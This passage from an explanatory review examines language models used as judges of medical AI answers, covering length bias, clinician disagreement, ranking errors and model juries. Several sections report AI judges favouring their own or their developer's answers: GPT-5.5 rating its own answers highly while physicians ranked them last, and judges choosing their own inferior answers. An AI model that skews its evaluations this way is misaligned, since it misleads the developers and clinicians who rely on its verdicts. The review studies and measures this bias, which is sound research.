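The model fits these results with a = 0, because X wins half the comparisons when the lengths are equal. The fitted b is 0.044 per word, which raises X's chance of winning to 90% when its answer is 50 words longer. X's length-controlled win rate is therefore 50%. The correction removes X's entire 16-point lead over an even result, although X gained that lead by giving better advice.

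Now suppose the extra 50 words were padding and the judge simply liked long answers. A length-controlled win rate of 50% would then be correct, but the verdicts, word counts and fitted model would be the same as before. Because the two cases can't be distinguished from the verdicts, a length-controlled win rate is best read as a warning. If it is close to the ordinary win rate, length probably isn't driving the result. If it differs a lot, someone has to read the longer answers to check whether the extra words are padding.

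The developer can also fit the same model to clinicians' choices on a sample of the pairs. If clinicians respond to length as strongly as the judge does, the judge may need no correction, unless clinicians also reward padding. If the judge's length coefficient, b, is much larger than the clinicians', the difference between the two is a better estimate of the judge's bias than b alone. The method works only if the length difference varies across pairs. If X's answers are always 50 words longer, the model can't separate the effect of length from X's general advantage.

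### Its own text or merely familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by comparing the win rates that AI judges and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers considered the result inconclusive.

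More recently, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used HealthBench, the collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria. They had 12 judges mark one another's text answers and compared each judge's scores with the majority vote of five judges from different families. GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The two Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers.

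GPT-5 was also 1.54 times as likely to overrate its own answers on a criterion as to overrate those of unrelated models. The effect was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy. No clinician graded the answers, so some of the 4 points may reflect the quality of GPT-5's answers, especially as the panel also rated it best of the 12 models. Even so, 4 points could change how two similar models rank.

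On a nonmedical test of following instructions, the same study found that open-weight judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers side by side than when they scored one answer or checked it against criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when another answer is shown beside it.

That explanation assumes that judges recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise them. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred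 whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the label was false.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a simpler explanation for why judges favour their own answers, which is that they favour familiar text. The paper measures familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text's next words. Nearly all the judges it covers favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judges had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge could favour its own answer without recognising it.

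Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing how a judge rates its own answers and equally predictable answers from other models. If familiarity is the whole cause, the preference should disappear. Pombal and colleagues ran this test on nine open-weight judges. Among the most predictable answers, the judges were 1.48 times as likely to overrate their own on programming tasks, but only 1.03 times as likely on HealthBench. The programming result counts against familiarity as the whole cause. The HealthBench result is little evidence either way, because these judges showed almost no self-preference there to begin with, with an average ratio of about 1.0. GPT-5 did show self-preference on HealthBench, but the test excluded it because its developer does not publish the necessary probabilities.

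On the programming tasks, the judges overrated their own answers 1.88 times as often as unrelated models' answers when they recognised the answers as theirs, and 0.72 times as often when they did not. This suggests that recognition could contribute to the bias, but the answers a judge recognises may also be its most typical, so familiarity could explain the difference too.

### Shared beliefs and hard questions

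In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to reduce judges' preference for their own answers by changing the answers rather than the judges. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave their reasons, then compared their own answers with other models'. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. When they replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the judges recognised and chose their own answers less often. Such small changes in wording should have little effect on a judge that reacts only to content.

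The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. With the styles matched, the judge seems to have picked the answer it agreed with. A judge of medical images could therefore choose the report that repeats its own misreading of the scan. Rewording can't remove this preference, and swapping in synonyms can change the meaning of a radiology report, because "protrusion" and "bulge" describe different things.

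A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a team tested this by swapping in another model's mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the following procedure:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's.
2. Measure how likely the judge is to choose its own answer anyway.
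3. Replace the judge's answer with a different model's answer that is also worse than the rival's.
4. Measure how likely the judge is to choose that one, and subtract.

Across nine collections of nonmedical questions, the judges were nearly as willing to choose another model's inferior answer as their own. Uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49% of the time, but chose another model's 18 points more often. GPT-5 decided which of these summaries were inferior, so that result was not compared with human judgments. Some of the larger judges still clearly preferred their own answers. On general-knowledge questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

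These results make it less likely that judges favour their own text mainly because it is theirs. But when a developer compares two models, a judge that misreads images in the same way as one of them will still favour that model, even without any preference for its own text.

### Hidden names and judges from other families

The easiest precaution is to hide which model wrote which answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured the effect of authorship labels separately from the effect of the writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, and then all ten scored the selections. Because every selection came from the same list, the wording did not reveal which model had made it.

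Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by about 0.4 points on average on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. The size of the effect may differ in medical comparisons, because this was a creative task in which selections were scored individually. Still, such labels can be hidden without depriving the judge of any information about an X-ray.

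Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removes only the bias caused by the name. The judges in Mahbub and Feng's study saw no labels and still favoured their own wrong answers. Even without a name, an answer has its author's usual wording and layout, which the judge may recognise or simply find familiar.

A judge from another family addresses more of the problem, since none of the answers it compares is its own. It can still be related to a candidate through training. LLaVA-Med was trained on conversations written by GPT-4, which then judged it against a model without that training. Pombal and colleagues note that most models probably share some training data or were trained on one another's outputs, and that there is no settled way to measure such links. Before choosing a judge, a developer should therefore check which companies built the candidates and which models produced their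 training data.

Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes. When five such judges graded 60 answers to instructions that all 12 models had failed to follow, they agreed more than chance would predict about which answers passed (Krippendorff's alpha 0.31), although every pass was an error. Changing the judge can also replace one bias with another. A developer who switches from Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro to avoid self-preference gets a judge with a much stronger bias toward padded answers, which helps whichever candidate writes longer reports.

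## Whether a ranking of models survives disagreement and error

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need every verdict to be right. If a judge's mistakes hurt both models equally, they partly cancel, and the better model can still rank higher after a few thousand comparisons. But a judge whose mistakes mainly hurt one model can rank the two in the wrong order, even if it agrees with clinicians most of the time. Clinicians also make mistakes, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

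### How much clinicians differ

Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eight clinicians to sort 30 invented patients, described in writing, into three categories of cardiovascular risk. Three senior cardiologists set the standard, after settling disagreements over three of the patients. The eight clinicians' weighted kappas with this standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled ratings had a kappa of 0.52. A human benchmark based on only one of these clinicians would therefore depend heavily on which one was chosen.

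Some of this variation was error rather than difference of opinion. For 20 of the 30 patients, a European guideline gives a formula for estimating risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other details. The researchers had language models extract these details from the descriptions, then applied the formula themselves. The results matched the cardiologists' standard with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.90. The average clinician's performance is therefore a poor guide to how well someone could do this task.

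### The highest agreement a judge can reach

Suppose two clinicians compare the same pairs of answers, with no ties, and agree on 75% of them. Suppose also that each pair has a true winner, and that each clinician misses it with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.75

This gives an e of about 0.15, so each clinician is right about 85% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with either of them on only about 85% of pairs, so a judge that reached 80% would be only about five percentage points below a perfect one.

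Correlations have a similar ceiling, the square root of the reliability of the human ratings. But a low ceiling doesn't fully explain every low correlation. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which covers how safe streets look to pedestrians, the model's correlation with the ratings was only 0.26, while the estimated ceiling was 0.74.

If a judge agrees with each clinician 75% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, we can conclude that it is equally skilled only if its errors are independent of theirs. Suppose a clinician is right on 85 of 100 pairs and the judge agrees with this clinician on 75. The judge could be right on as many as 90 pairs, if it avoids all 15 of the clinician's mistakes, or as few as 60, if it repeats them all. Shared mistakes are quite possible, since a clinician in a hurry and a language model may both prefer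 the longer answer.

A judge also gains an advantage when researchers compare it with the clinicians' consensus, as in the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues. If three clinicians are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. A judge that is also right 85% of the time would seem better than the clinicians, because it would agree with the majority on 81% of pairs while they would agree with each other on 75%. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), which used nonmedical images, a judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58 with each of four annotators but 0.73 with their consensus.

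In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, three clinicians labelled text answers and agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.640. A panel of three judge models agreed with the individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.732. The researchers sensibly do not treat the higher figure as evidence that the models have greater expertise, because the panel's verdict was a majority vote.

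### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Now suppose that model X truly gives the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs and model Y in the other 40. The judge wrongly gives a share a of X's wins to Y, and a share b of Y's wins to X. If w is X's true win rate, the judge will report:

X's reported win rate = w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b

| Judge's errors | X's wins kept | Y's wins given to X | X's reported win rate | Agreement with the truth |
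|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 30% of X's wins and 30% of Y's | 42 | 12 | 54% | 70% |
| 40% of X's wins and 10% of Y's | 36 | 4 | 40% | 72% |

With even errors, X still leads, but by less. To detect that lead, the developer needs a margin of error below 4 points instead of 10, which takes about 600 pairs instead of the roughly 90 needed with a perfect judge. With the one-sided errors in the last row, Y wins even though the judge agrees with the truth slightly more often, and more comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

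If X truly wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the judge produces a tie when it wrongly takes 10 more wins from X than it wrongly gives to X. Ten errors are enough if they all go against X, so even 90% agreement doesn't guarantee the right order. If X's true win rate were 52%, two such errors would be enough. High agreement is therefore most reassuring when the true gap between the models is wide.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker argue that a judge's inconsistent verdicts, and its disagreements with people, come mostly from pairs of similar quality. Those pairs contribute least to a ranking when some candidates are much better than others. This is a good reason not to reject a judge for a low agreement rate alone, but it applies less when a developer compares two versions of one radiology model, because most of those pairs may be close in quality.

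The judge's verdicts alone do not show which kind of error it makes. A 40% win rate for model X could come from the biased judge in the table or from an accurate judge and a weaker model X. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general mathematical setting. Imperfect judges' scores identify the true ranking only under conditions that depend partly on how consistent the judges are and how far apart the candidates are. Clinicians' labels can supply the information needed to correct the win rate.

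Judging errors that favour one model over another may already have changed a medical ranking. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four companies' models answered 50 health conversations from which the researcher had removed details, and one model from each company judged all the text answers. Judges tended to favour their own company's model, even after adjustment for each judge's general leniency, and the advantage for GPT-5.5 was about 10 percentage points. Excluding each model's own judge changed which model appeared to give the fewest overconfident answers, but with only 50 conversations, the models were too close to establish which was best.

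### Physicians and judges on 620 real questions

In June 2026, Feng and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of AI judges with medical specialists. The comparison used text answers to questions that US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for clinical questions. An AI model lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details, and then OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them.

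The 149 physicians worked in 36 states, and each received questions from their own specialty. For each question, they saw two answers in random order and identical formatting, without the systems' names. They compared the answers on five criteria, choosing for each one of five options from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They made 1,156 comparisons covering 620 questions and 30 specialties. About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the others also saw the citations.

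The table shows the win differences in percentage points for the physicians who saw only the text:

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

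OpenEvidence came first and GPT-5.5 last on every criterion. The order of Claude and Gemini is much less certain. On accuracy, they are 0.6 points apart, and the 95% interval around each figure extends about 8 points either way.

Feng and colleagues report that physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. But they counted ratings within one step of each other as agreement, so "about equal" agreed with "A is somewhat better". By this rule, two people who picked at random among the three middle options would agree 78% of the time. The physicians' weighted kappas were only 0.23 to 0.38, and 0.09 for verifiability. The 85% ceiling calculated above for 75% agreement doesn't apply here, because that calculation required both raters to pick the same winner.

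*PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that talk to patients, uses the same lenient measure. Its jury of models scored within one point of clinicians in 79% to 93% of ratings. On triage quality, the figure was 84%, higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other by the same measure. A judge that is always within one point of clinicians can still choose the wrong winner if the two candidates are less than a point apart.

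Answer length strongly affected the physicians' ratings in the study by Feng and colleagues. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference for completeness was −41 points when its answer was shorter and +29 when it was longer. For accuracy, it was −23 when shorter and +2 when longer. Claude and Gemini also had negative win differences for accuracy when their answers were shorter and positive ones when they were longer.

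Physicians may have preferred longer answers because they contained more useful information or because of the length itself, but nobody tested which. OpenEvidence still led on all five criteria when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't explain its first place, though it may explain part of GPT-5.5's last place.

### Same winner, different order

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini then judged the same pairs on the same criteria, also without seeing the systems' names. Compared with the physicians, they generally ranked the same system first but ordered the rest differently and found larger gaps between systems.

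Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, averaged over the criteria. Four systems form only six pairs, so tau can take just seven values on each criterion. A random order would reach 0.33 or more 38% of the time. The averages are easier to interpret as counts, since five criteria with six pairs each make 30 pairs of systems:

| Judge | Mean Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
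|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Guessing would produce 15 errors on average. Gemini made eight, which is clearly better, and some of those may concern the order of Claude and Gemini, which the physicians did not firmly establish. GPT-5.5's result is harder to explain this way, because it rated its own answers highly, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians consistently put them last.

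The agreement on the best system had exceptions. GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have ranked another system above OpenEvidence on at least one criterion, because their average taus were negative. A judge that puts the right system first gets at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau on that criterion cannot be negative.

OpenEvidence, whose tool won, supplied the questions, recruited and paid the physicians, and helped plan the data collection. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician planned the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among physicians who had an account with it and by 23 among those who did not, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole result. Its lead was smaller, at 14 points, on questions from HealthBench, which did not come from its users.

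Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. Physicians may also send OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of OpenEvidence's lead than on the comparison with AI judges, because the judges and the physicians disagreed mainly about the other three systems.

Human rankings can also change with study design. Feng and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, also from June 2026, in which general-purpose models outperformed specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. In that study, 12 physicians from one institution scored answers one at a time on a four-point scale, and the questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with one panel would have contradicted the other's ranking.

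### What newer judges do

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, published in November, Han and Kim (2026) tested some of them on general chat rather than medicine. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. Five judges assessed each pair in both orders, and Han and Kim used the verdicts to rank nine models.

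| Judge | Kappa with people's votes | Kendall's tau with people's ranking | Pairs of models in the voters' order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 |
| Majority of all five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 32 |

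The first two rows are good evidence that a ranking can stay much the same despite a great deal of disagreement. Flash-Lite's kappa was only 0.302, yet it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models as the voters did. The kappas are lower than they might be because the researchers left out comparisons that people had called ties, so any tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement.

More verdicts helped only some of the judges. People had a fairly clear preference in 23 pairs of models. With samples of 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite nearly always picked the model people preferred in 22 of those pairs. Luna failed to do so reliably in 16 of the 23, even with samples of up to 100. Its errors favored Anthropic's models, which it scored about 25 percentage points higher than people did. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off and might have done better with a different setting.

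Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did worse than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite, and both ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh. A stronger judge may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than a casual voter does, but the researchers didn't test this. Each comparison had only one vote, from an ordinary user, so the results don't show which judge would best match a radiologist.

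Developers without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating it with another company's model. In this study, Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the winner in all 23 clearer pairs, but both were wrong on one of them. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but only 8 of the 23 pairs still had a conclusion.

There is little evidence on how newer judges perform on clinical content. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compares four judges with an expert panel on simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. All four gave higher overall ratings than the experts. Claude Fable 5 differed from the panel by 0.76 points on average and Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.60, so the newer model was no closer. The gaps also varied with the system that played the counsellor, which can change a ranking.

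*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranks medical answers with several AI judges, but its physician review is still incomplete. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Feng and colleagues' comparison using the newest frontier models as judges.

### Why a jury often fails to help

Evaluations of medical AI often use a jury of models, as Bedi and colleagues did for MedHELM. Because different models make different mistakes, a majority vote removes many random errors, but it does little against a bias that all the models share.

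Suppose three judges each get 40% of X's wins and 10% of Y's wins wrong, as in the earlier example, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority vote gets 35% of X's wins and 3% of Y's wrong. Agreement with the truth, the usual measure, rises from 72% to 78%, but X's reported win rate stays at 40%, so the vote still picks the wrong model. Correcting this would require judges whose biases run in opposite directions.

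In practice, jurors' errors are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges a jury is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39 on the main set, so nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 2.6.

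All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators disagreed on some of the questions, so a few of these shared errors may have been defensible answers.

The jury was no better than its best member in several studies:

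| Study and material | Measure | Jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main set | Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set | Accuracy | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third set | Accuracy | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Han and Kim, general chat | Kendall's tau | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Feng and colleagues, clinical text | Kendall's tau | −0.067 | 0.467 |

The clinical result may be so low because GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, was one of the three models available for the jury. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, the jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, and its best member's was 0.75. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that no jury clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven further sets of ratings. It also found that a jury of three language models gave the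 same wrong answer in 82 of the 83 cases it examined where Jev, a different type of judge model, was confidently wrong.

Comparing a jury with the best single judge is somewhat unfair, because a developer can identify the best judge only after checking every judge's verdicts against people's. Using a jury avoids the risk of choosing the worst judge. In the study of users with signs of psychosis, single judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, so a developer who picked one at random would probably have done worse than with the jury.

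In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the ten-model jury matched physicians substantially better than any one of its members did. The jurors only had to check summaries for facts that physicians had already chosen as important, which probably left less room for a shared bias. Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison with clinicians on broader criteria, in which combining five judges brought only limited improvement.

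### A ranking based on patients' scans

In one large medical ranking, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, ten models diagnosed patients at a South African hospital from their notes, laboratory results and scans, including X-rays, CT and MRI. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of 300 patients, and a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 compared the models' answers with these diagnoses. These three models did not see the scans, so the study tests their ability to compare texts but not to read images.

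The jury's scores were about one point lower than the specialists' on a five-point scale, but a constant difference doesn't change a ranking. The three jurors ranked the models in very similar orders, with rank correlations of at least 0.89. All three put GPT-5.1 first and the hospital's original ward diagnoses last, and none systematically favoured its own answers.

This agreement is encouraging, but jurors that share a bias would also agree. The specialists scored only one AI answer per patient, and those answers came from 23 models, or about 13 per model. That is too few to produce a reliable human ranking to compare with the jury's.

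The researchers also checked the human standard for errors. They picked 20 patients on whom the models and the specialists disagreed most, and asked the most senior specialists to decide the diagnoses. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels when measured against those diagnoses. GPT-5.1 stayed first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second place to seventh.

The senior specialists had seen the models' diagnoses, which may have swayed them. Also, 20 extreme cases aren't enough to rank ten models reliably. Still, the original panels were probably wrong about some of these patients. If one model was right in such cases more often than the others, a judge that followed the panels would rank it too low.
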